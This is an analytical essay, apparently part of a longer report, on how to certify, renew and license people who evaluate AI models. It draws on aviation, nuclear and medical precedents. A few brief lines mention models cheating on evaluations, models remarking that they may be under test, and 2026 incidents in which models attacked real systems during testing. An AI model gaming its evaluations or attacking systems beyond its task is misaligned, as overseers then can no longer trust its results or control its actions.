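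Even the people who write the tests can fall behind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes METR's software tasks as nearly too easy to tell the newest models apart. In March, she thought her colleagues might struggle to write tasks hard enough to last the year. They did add much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An exam board that revises its questions every few years could not have kept up.

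An assessor's own skill can go out of date too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts "much too conservative", after METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model before it. Assessing is a different skill from forecasting, but it relies on similar expectations. An assessor who still thinks that five hours is near the limit may accept a model's failure on a six-hour task, when a colleague with more recent experience would suspect a broken test. Cotra noticed her error quickly because she follows the results closely, but an assessor who has stopped running evaluations may not notice for a year.

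Some questions have no agreed answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An examiner couldn't fairly mark a candidate's conclusion from that evidence as right or wrong.

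Evaluators of ordinary business software have the same difficulty. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says she has to help every client define a good result. An examiner can still check whether a candidate reports the result under each reasonable interpretation, as METR did when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score with cheating counted both ways.

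Finally, somebody may alter the system after the sign-off. Fathom warns that an AI system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A person's sign-off may also go out of date if it depends on knowing a particular system. The engineer at the online shop, for example, may have learned how its customer-service model goes wrong with refunds. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, he may be watching for the wrong errors, even though neither he nor the shop has changed anything.

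### What practitioners said about certificates

Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, held 15 interviews for *Going pro?* between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation. But Groves and colleagues warn that certificates may soon be outdated, because AI systems keep changing during the long time it takes to develop a rigorous scheme. Holders might then have to do much of their work outside what the certificate covers. A change in the law could have the same effect on anyone certified to audit under the old one.

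One interviewee wanted a certificate that would still imply competence in a fast-moving field, but also be "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all". Technical standards show how hard it is to do both. Another interviewee complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, by doing either very little work or an enormous amount.

Vague standards stay current because they require so little. New York City's law on hiring software has the opposite fault, since an exact standard can make everyone measure the same wrong thing for years. The law requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software favours different groups of people. Interviewees pointed out that this ratio leaves out accuracy, so software that chose applicants at random could do well.

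Groves and colleagues recommend splitting certification into "tracks" that people can add to over time, such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. Privacy professionals already add a healthcare certificate to a general one in a similar way. The study also cites toxicologists, who recertify every five years, though that interval would be far too long for evaluators of frontier models.

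The study is useful mainly as a record of practitioners' worries. Fifteen people can't represent the field, and many of them thought their own organisation was best placed to run certification. Fathom's article isn't wholly independent support, because Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, took part in both. The study also raises the possibility, which people who sell certificates have little reason to mention, that experienced evaluators won't bother to get certified and that a certificate could then suggest its holder is a beginner.

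### Ten doublings

Certification bodies commonly redo their task analysis every three to five years. The American boards that license nurses do it every three years, and the results take time to reach candidates. The nursing exam introduced in April 2023 was based on a 2021 analysis, which was five years old when the next version replaced it in 2026. That delay is probably acceptable for tasks that change slowly, such as taking blood pressure.

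AI models change much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. Either figure shows how much the models would change during the life of a certificate if the trend held:

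growth in task length = 2^(months between renewals ÷ months per doubling)

| Time between renewals | Doublings, at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times | 35 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | about 104,000 times | 380 times |

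The best public models now reach tasks that take people about 27 hours, so ten more doublings would bring them to tasks that take nearly 14 years of full-time human work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR would struggle to check. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take.

The trend may also exaggerate how fast models improve at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with the task lengths OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

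Even a perfect measure of the models wouldn't show how fast an evaluator's skills go out of date. After a thousandfold increase in the length of the tasks models can complete, an evaluator still needs to hold back test items, check the grader against human marks and give a margin of error, and the statistics behind those jobs haven't changed in decades. But a small change in a model can immediately make a skill much less useful. If models stop mentioning that they might be in a test, skill at finding such remarks in transcripts loses most of its value, even if the length of the tasks they can complete hasn't changed.

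Any renewal interval for model evaluators is a guess until somebody measures how quickly their certificates go out of date. A certification body could do this by giving one new exercise to people who passed three, six and twelve months ago and comparing the pass rates. It would also need to test some newly certified people, in case the new exercise is harder than the earlier ones.

### How aviation grades a change

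Aircraft change too, and aviation has a way to retrain pilots on only the differences. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, an FAA Flight Standardization Board compares the new "candidate" aircraft with an existing "base" aircraft, using tests set out in FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025). Pilots compare how the two aircraft handle, the board checks whether the proposed training covers the differences between their systems, and another test deals with currency. If the aircraft are too different, pilots need the full training for a new type rating.

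The board grades the differences from A to E:

- **Level A:** pilots can learn the differences by reading.
- **Level B:** they need some teaching, such as a computer course or a video.
- **Level C:** they practise with the changed systems on a training device.
- **Level D:** they practise manoeuvres on a more capable device.
- **Level E:** they need a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and usually a new type rating.

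The grading can also spare pilots practice they don't need. The FAA found that the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handle similarly enough that it gave pilots of one credit for recent experience in another (Federal Register, 2007). The A320 is a short-haul aircraft with two engines and the A340 is a long-haul aircraft with four, so the FAA was judging the pilot's task rather than the aircraft's size. The FAA usually allows credit when the differences are no greater than Level D.

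This system is sensible and much better than retraining everyone from the beginning or pretending nothing has changed, but the board needs to know what the manufacturer changed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and the 737 MAX, the twelfth aircraft derived from it, in March 2017. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and one of Boeing's design objectives was Level B training, which requires no simulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

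The MAX had larger engines, which affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, as happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

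Many pilots hadn't known that MCAS existed. Krisher (2020) reports the committee's finding that Boeing wanted to keep details of MCAS from the FAA so that the agency wouldn't require more training. According to the committee's account, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing decided in 2013 not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function" because it feared "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to that decision.

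Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond to MCAS in about four seconds. According to CBS News, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Krisher adds that four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the slow response, but that investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they blame the crashes on Boeing's design, its management and weak oversight by the FAA, as well as on training. Even a pilot who knew all about MCAS would have had very little time to stop it. But the pilots' certificates also failed in a way that matters for AI. Each pilot had a valid 737 rating, and it covered the MAX because the people who graded the change didn't know enough about it.

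Boeing knew the most about the change and had the strongest reason to call it small. AI developers are often in the same position. A company that describes a new model as a minor update can avoid delays and extra tests, and an outside evaluator may have no way to tell whether the description is fair.

The regulators responded to the crashes partly by changing the training. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported that by late 2020 they were expected to require simulator sessions for all MAX pilots, even those who had flown older 737s, and the FAA did so that November. According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the FAA must now also include pilots from American and foreign airlines, with different amounts of experience, when it evaluates training for new airliners. This is a good reform, because a test pilot who expects a fault is a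 poor guide to how a tired first officer will react.

The guidance itself went out of date. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, found that the section on difference levels in the FAA's *AC 120-53B* (2013) no longer reflected current training methods or simulators. The FAA replaced that document in September 2025, nearly twelve years after issuing it. Evaluators who copy aviation's system will need to revise theirs far more often.

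### When a nuclear plant changes

Operators at American nuclear plants keep their licences when a plant is modified, but the plant retrains them on what has changed. Federal rules require the requalification programme to keep every licensed operator aware of changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence.

Suppose a plant replaces its steam generator controller with a digital one during a refuelling shutdown. The trainers look up the task "Respond to steam generator level controller failures" and ask what is different. Perhaps the old controller drifted slowly when its sensor failed, while the new one freezes at the last good reading. The operator then has a different clue to look for and less time to find it. The trainers rewrite the lesson and the test, engineers update the simulator, and the operators practise before they run the reactor with the new controller.

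The plant can do this because it has linked each lesson to a task, so the trainers can find the few lessons that a new controller affects. It also employs the engineers who make the change and the operators who have to work with it. An outside model evaluator depends on the developer to say what has changed. Developers could give evaluators a notice before each release that lists changes to the model's tools, safeguards and visible reasoning, though a developer could omit a change it wanted to hide.

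The nuclear approach also has weaknesses. An operator can count as "aware" of a change after reading and initialling a memo. Ten changes, each too minor for a simulator session, can also together make the control room behave quite differently from how it did when the operator took the licensing exam.

### Ending a sign-off when something happens

A model evaluator's sign-off could end when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. A scale like aviation's would avoid retesting everyone after every release:

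| What has changed | What the evaluator does before signing alone again |
|---|---|
| A new version of a familiar model, with the same tools and access | Reads the developer's notes and reruns some known tasks |
| A new grader or testing tool | Does a practice run while a colleague checks the marks |
| A new way for the model to act, such as live internet access | Repeats the containment and transcript parts of the exercise |
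| Evidence that models can defeat a method the evaluator uses | Stops signing results that depend on it until she passes a new exercise |

This works well for altered systems and fairly well for outdated task lists. It doesn't help when experts disagree about the right answer, and it works only if somebody notices the event. The developer shouldn't grade its own changes, for the same reason that Boeing shouldn't have graded its own. Rerunning known tasks provides an independent check, but an unchanged model's score can vary by a few points by chance, and the tasks may not test what has changed.

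An event such as a major release also affects all evaluators at once. Suppose 300 of them have to repeat part of the exercise, and each needs two assessors for half a day. That takes 300 days of assessors' time, so a field with only 40 assessors would need all of them full-time for a week and a half, just when developers want the new model tested. Evaluators could keep working under supervision while they wait, but their supervisors would need to have passed first.

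### Signing off one task at a time

If each task has its own sign-off, a change in the work invalidates only the sign-offs for the tasks it affects. When models gain internet access, an evaluator might have to prove again that she can contain them, while her sign-off for stating uncertainty remains valid. This is the main attraction of modular tracks, although the tracks that Groves and colleagues suggest are much broader than single tasks.

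If the practitioner's figure is right and 80% of the methods change when evaluators move from chatbots to agents, most of the separate sign-offs would end anyway. Separate sign-offs save the most work when changes are small and frequent.

They also miss the connections between tasks. In the exercise with planted faults, a candidate could find two of the three and still reach the wrong conclusion. Three people might each catch one of those faults in a separate test even though none of them could catch all three, and no employer would want to discover that from a real report. Some version of the full exercise is still necessary.

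Customers may also not understand eight separate sign-offs. Brown says in Fathom's article that clients already can't tell who is able to do the work. A list of modules might make that worse, or let a weak evaluator show six impressive-looking entries without the two that matter.

### Renewing more often

Short renewal periods are the simplest remedy, because certificates expire on a schedule and nobody has to declare that the work has changed. Security testers' certificates work the same way on a slower, three-year cycle. The difficulty with frequent renewal is the cost.

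This example uses the same 300 evaluators and assumes that each renewal takes six days of assessors' time, the earlier estimate for the full exercise. It also assumes that everyone is competent on the day they renew, and that 3% of those still competent lose their competence each month. The 3% is invented because nobody has measured the real figure.

| Renewal interval | Holders who are competent on an average day | Assessors needed full time |
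|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 61% | 3 |
| 1 year | 84% | 8 |
| 6 months | 91% | 16 |
| 3 months | 96% | 32 |

Shortening the certificate's term from three years to one is clearly worth the five extra assessors it would require. Shortening it from six months to three would require 16 more, out of a field of 40, to raise the share of competent holders by five percentage points. Those assessors would have little time to run evaluations, so their own skills would start to go out of date.

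Renewing a certificate by taking a course instead of an exam would cost less but prove little about competence. Short renewal periods are also useless if the exam hasn't changed, because an evaluator who passes the same 2024 exercise every six months is only getting better at that exercise.

### Certifying judgement instead of tools

A certificate could instead concentrate on skills that change slowly: asking a clear question, designing a fair test and knowing what the result can't show. Some evidence suggests these skills will stay useful for a while. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

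An assessor could test judgement by giving candidates a problem with no ready-made solution. In Fathom's article, Chowdhury describes a client in the car industry that worried its AI assistant might distract drivers. No existing test measured this, so her company had to invent one. Candidates could have a day to invent a test for a similar problem, using a testing tool that the assessor built for the exam. This would also show how quickly they learn an unfamiliar tool, which is probably more useful to a future employer than knowledge of last year's tool.

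Assessors would disagree more about these answers than about whether a candidate had found a leaked file. They could agree beforehand on the main points, such as whether the candidate defined distraction and tested more than one kind of driver, but a good answer might contain something they hadn't thought of. Each problem would also take a lot of work to write and be hard to reuse once candidates had talked about it.

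Running a test takes up-to-date practical skill as well as judgement. Somebody with excellent judgement who last set up an agent two years ago may leave it connected to the internet by mistake. Model evaluators could copy Britain's security testers by holding a lasting certificate for method and judgement, and short-lived sign-offs for particular tasks.

Every sign-off should at least state the date, the models and tools the evaluator used, and what those models could access. Recording this takes almost no effort. A developer could then see that a candidate had last contained an agent in March, and that the agent had no internet access, and decide whether that experience was enough for the model it wanted tested in December.

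## What is being certified when an AI system does most of the work?

A sign-off that lists the date, the models and the tools doesn't show how much of the work the person did. A model evaluator can now ask an AI agent to set up a test, run it overnight, mark the answers and draft the report. If she signs the report the next day, a reader can't tell how long she spent checking it.

### How much AI does at a leading laboratory

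The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. This share is a loose measure of who does the work, because deciding what to build and finding out why it fails can take longer than writing the code.

How often a person had to step in is a more useful measure. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure is also imprecise, since a one-line correction and a week of debugging could both count.

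Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some parts of the work, but humans remain involved. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His statement doesn't fit easily with the report. Perhaps AI does a lot of the work but something else, such as computing power, still limits the overall pace. Either way, engineers at Google are doing less of the work by hand and approving more of it.

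### What the signature means

A signature on work can mean that the signer could have done it herself, that she checked it, or that she will take responsibility for it if it is wrong. All three were usually true of the same person, such as an aircraft mechanic who signs for an apprentice's repair, so readers seldom had to ask which was meant.

With AI, different people or systems can produce a piece of work, check it and be responsible for it. For example, an engineer can test and approve code in a language he can't write, and a manager can be responsible for a report she has never opened.

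Suppose an agent sorts 3,000 transcripts into honest attempts and cheating. The evaluator checks a random 100 of them and finds no mistakes. She could have sorted all 3,000 herself in a month, but she has checked only the sample. That sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 90 transcripts. If changing 90 labels could reverse the conclusion, she needs to check more before signing. Otherwise she can sign, provided the report says what she checked.

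A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know that somebody checked the evaluation. Being able to do the work matters mainly because it helps people check it, and how much it helps depends on the task. Anyone can see whether a refund reached the right customer, but an evaluator who has never built a grader may not think to ask whether the grader rejects correct answers in an unusual format.

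### Narrower credentials and liability

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that institutions have long relied on competent-looking work coming from competent people. It argues that AI makes this assumption unreliable because the cost of producing plausible work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. A licence still controls who may sign, but licensing rules have "no vocabulary for what the credential asserts" when the substance of the work came from elsewhere.

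Lovén suggests several replacements. Narrower credentials could cover a specific AI-assisted workflow instead of the whole practitioner. Others could make holders strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, which normally means they are liable for harm even if they were careful. Auditors could also certify the workflow itself.

A narrow credential would at least be clear. It might state that an evaluator can use a particular agent to sort transcripts and can catch its usual mistakes. Lovén compares this to a pilot's type rating, but pilots also need a general certificate, so the comparison supports adding narrow credentials to a broad one. Someone who held only the narrow credential might run the workflow for months without trouble and then not know what to do when it failed in a new way. AI tools also change much faster than airliners, so the credential would need frequent renewal.

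Strict liability is attractive because nobody has to prove how long the signer spent checking, and she has a reason to refuse anything she can't check. It could work for the online shop's refunds, where the losses are small and easy to trace, but it suits model evaluation badly. A missed ability could contribute to a disaster costing more than any evaluator or her insurer could pay, or it could cause no harm for years, so that a careless evaluator never pays anything. Careful people might stop signing and leave the job to people with little to lose. And if an employer allows two hours to review a week of an agent's work, the penalty falls on the signer, who didn't set the deadline.

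Auditing the workflow is the most promising of these ideas for model evaluation. An auditor could insert errors into the agent's output and see whether they reach the final report. But the auditor would learn little about how any one team member would perform elsewhere, so the audit can't replace individual certification.

Lovén's essay is an opinion piece and doesn't test any of these credentials. Its title also overstates the case. The essay describes "competent-looking judgment" as abundant, but it counts verified claims among the things becoming scarce, and verifying a claim takes judgement too. It makes a better case for testing people on checking than for thinking that their judgement has lost its value.

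### Learning with an AI assistant

If checking depends on understanding, it matters whether people who work with AI still acquire that understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

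The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 67% and 50%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them.

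The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
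| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Still, the two people who had the AI write their code and then asked about it had a higher average than those who asked only about concepts.

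The experiment shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. One critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) similarly says the study is about "learning things that are new to you". The study lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a much older model than those used in today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since agents need even less from the user. The debugging result is the most worrying for supervisors of AI work, because finding out why code is wrong is a large part of their job.

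*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI code to a loss of comprehension, and concludes that AI-assisted development is a trainable skill "which seniority does not reliably supply". An employer's most experienced engineer may therefore not be its best reviewer of AI code. The study also found that shared team conventions can help people understand code they didn't write.

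### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

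In the three months before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The comparison covers 1,443 examinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The tool may not be the whole cause of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection with the tool on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. That smaller drop could be chance, but if it is real, a loss of unaided skill wouldn't by itself explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged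 caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

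Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish drop was real, it may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help model evaluators much, since they are unlikely to go months without AI. Training with AI may help beginners, however. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that it improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

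Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul pilots, who get less practice at landing, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Neither study followed the same pilots over the years, so neither can show how fast a skill fades.

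Supervising AI is more like the thinking a pilot does than like flying by hand. An evaluator might still remember how to write a grading program but have lost the habit of asking whether a score makes sense. She could also sign 50 AI-assisted reports in a year without reading a single transcript before the AI summarised it, and still meet any rule on recent practice that only counts reports. Her record should therefore show which parts of the work she did or checked without AI.

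### Three ways to test people

| Test | What a pass shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Working without AI | The candidate understands the work | Whether she can direct an AI system and question its answers |
| Working with AI | The candidate and the tool produce good work together | Whether the candidate added anything |
| Checking AI work that contains known errors | The candidate notices mistakes and can explain them | Mistakes that the assessor didn't think to include |

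A test without AI is the easiest to interpret, but it needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers had to move to a platform that let them record participants' screens. A certification body that sends candidates an online exam and asks them not to use AI should expect a similar rate of violations, or a higher one because a certificate is at stake.

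Supervised tests without AI may still pick out the right people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines 10,419 competitive programmers and suggests that supervised, AI-free contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practice. The paper cautions that its field data don't prove that AI caused the differences between the two groups. But such tests can reward skills that no longer matter much. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with an AI query or a web search. An unaided exam for engineers should likewise focus on reading code, debugging it and explaining the ideas behind it.

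Letting candidates use AI makes a test more realistic, but a weak candidate can pass because the tool is strong. The assessor should first give the same task to the AI alone. If the AI scores 80 out of 100 and a candidate using it scores 82, she has added very little, even though 82 looks like a comfortable pass. Some candidates will score below 80 because they overrule the AI when it is right. Every candidate has to use the same tool, and the assessor has to test the AI alone again whenever the tool changes.

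When evaluators sign off on AI work, they vouch that they have checked it. Having candidates check work with known errors is the closest test of this, so it should count the most in certifying evaluators. The exercise with planted faults is one such test. Candidates should have their usual AI tools, because they will have them at work, but they should have to explain each error without them.

The main weakness of this test is that candidates know there is something to find. Suppose half the exam items contain an error, and a candidate does well, catching 90% of the errors and wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct items. At work, perhaps only 20 items in 1,000 are wrong. At the same rates, she would catch 18 of them but also raise 98 false alarms, so only about one objection in six would be right. After a few months of this, she or her colleagues may stop taking her objections seriously.

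Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real bomb. Some X-ray machines therefore occasionally insert an image of a fake weapon and record whether the screener notices. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI-written code or draft evaluations, as long as somebody removes the errors before the work reaches a client. The employer would learn how well its reviewers check routine work when they don't know they are being tested.

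## Should AI engineers and evaluators be licensed?

An employer can test its reviewers by planting errors for them to find, but no law requires this, and the employer can keep a reviewer who misses every error. Licensing would remove that choice, because nobody could legally do the work without passing a test. Several lawyers and professional bodies want AI engineers to be licensed, but most of them have written much less about evaluators.

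### The case for a licence

The most detailed proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Sharma begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict how the disease would spread. One review she cites examined 62 diagnostic and prognostic models and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using some of the tools, and at least one team had built, tested and deployed its system within four weeks. Sharma blames basic mistakes in training and testing, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals.

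She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. At its simplest, this would set a minimum standard of competence. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of skill to enter the profession, would have to follow its technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood for breaking them.

A licence would also give engineers a duty to people other than their employer. American courts have generally refused to hear software malpractice claims, partly because no licensing system binds developers to a professional standard. If a licensed engineer carelessly built a tool that missed tumours, a patient could sue the engineer personally, even if the patient had never dealt with the company that made the tool. Professionals can't use a contract to escape this liability to third parties.

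Sharma argues that licensing would give AI engineers the power to refuse unsafe instructions. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if doing so would require malpractice. Likewise, an AI engineer told to skip a safety test could answer that skipping it would put her licence at risk. Her manager couldn't simply give the job to a more obliging colleague, because that colleague would need a licence too.

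This power depends on the profession having a rule that fits the case. An engineer can point to the rules if they require a certain test before release, but if she only thinks the testing was too short, she is in much the same position as now. An evaluator who doesn't want to sign a report would have the same difficulty, since the reasons for refusing are often matters of judgement.

Licensed engineers would get some protection in return. Courts would compare their work with what competent colleagues customarily do, so a jury couldn't assume negligence just because something went wrong. That is fair to the engineers, but if most of the field tests models badly, a bad test would meet the standard. Sharma expects the threat of lawsuits to push the profession to write better standards. That may well happen, but the first people harmed would have to sue under the old ones.

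The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) relies more on personal accountability. Its members include holders of the Professional Engineer licence, which American states issue and civil engineers often need. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same licensing standards. This would cover an engineer working on software for a dam, but presumably not one working on film recommendations. NSPE may be right about systems like dam software, but it has an interest in extending a licensing system that its own members belong to.

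The head of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, has called for licensing and for a register of computer scientists who work on AI for critical infrastructure or where lives are at risk, according to Digital Watch's *Trust in the age of AI*. Employers could check the register, and whoever kept it could presumably remove people who did dangerous work. It would need legal force to stop companies from hiring them anyway.

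Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, propose in the Law Gazette to regulate anyone "who develops AI systems in the course of business", whatever that person's title or degree. British financial regulation already regulates people according to what they do. It covers firms as well as individuals, and Turner and Goodman want AI regulation to cover both too.

Regulating by function would stop people from escaping the rules by changing their job title, but this definition is very broad. It would cover an engineer who adjusts an online shop's customer-service model as well as one who trains a frontier model. It is unclear whether it would cover outside evaluators, who test systems that others developed.

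Sharma would let a licensing board decide whether "AI engineering" includes testing a model or compiling its training data. She would exempt academic research and open-source work because, she argues, those engineers aren't building products for the public. This exemption looks too broad for frontier models if company laboratories can use it. In several of the 2026 incidents, models attacked real systems during evaluations, when no customer was using them and the developers could have called the work research.

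According to Fordham, a witness mentioned her proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, could see the appeal but wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that the idea "never seemed feasible". He had reason to be doubtful, because engineers had already tried licensing with software.

### The software engineering precedent

Since 1937, Texas has required anyone who uses "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence. In June 1998 its engineering board voted to license software engineers, making Texas the first state to do so. Opponents warned that technology companies would leave, but a 1999 bill to halt the licensing, at least temporarily, died in committee.

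Donald Bagert, who sat on the board's advisory committee, reviewed the results in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002). He knew of no evidence that companies had left, but four years after the vote, only 44 people held a current licence in software engineering. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip both of the usual exams if they supplied more references and accepted closer scrutiny. Bagert credits this waiver with much of the smooth start. It also meant that the early licences rested on experience and references from other engineers rather than on a test of software engineering.

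In 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The next year the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

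John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the subject, gave its reasons for opposing licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Some concerned the Professional Engineer licence. Applicants first had to pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and preparing for it would have taken time away from studying software. Most states also licensed people simply as "Professional Engineer" and left them to judge which jobs they were competent to do.

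Other reasons apply just as well to AI:

- Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and most states' licences lasted for life.
- Candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so the exams had become entirely multiple-choice, a format that Knight and Leveson thought could hardly test skill with safety-critical software.
- Engineers had no agreed and complete body of knowledge about such software for an exam to cover.
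- Where employers were short of engineers, nobody would accept an exam that failed large numbers of people, so it would test only minimal competence.

The most damaging point was that nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company in industry, and those engineers wrote most safety-critical software. An employee writing pacemaker software would not have needed a licence, although a consultant would have. Frontier AI developers also rely on employees, so a law that kept this exemption would miss most of the people it was meant for.

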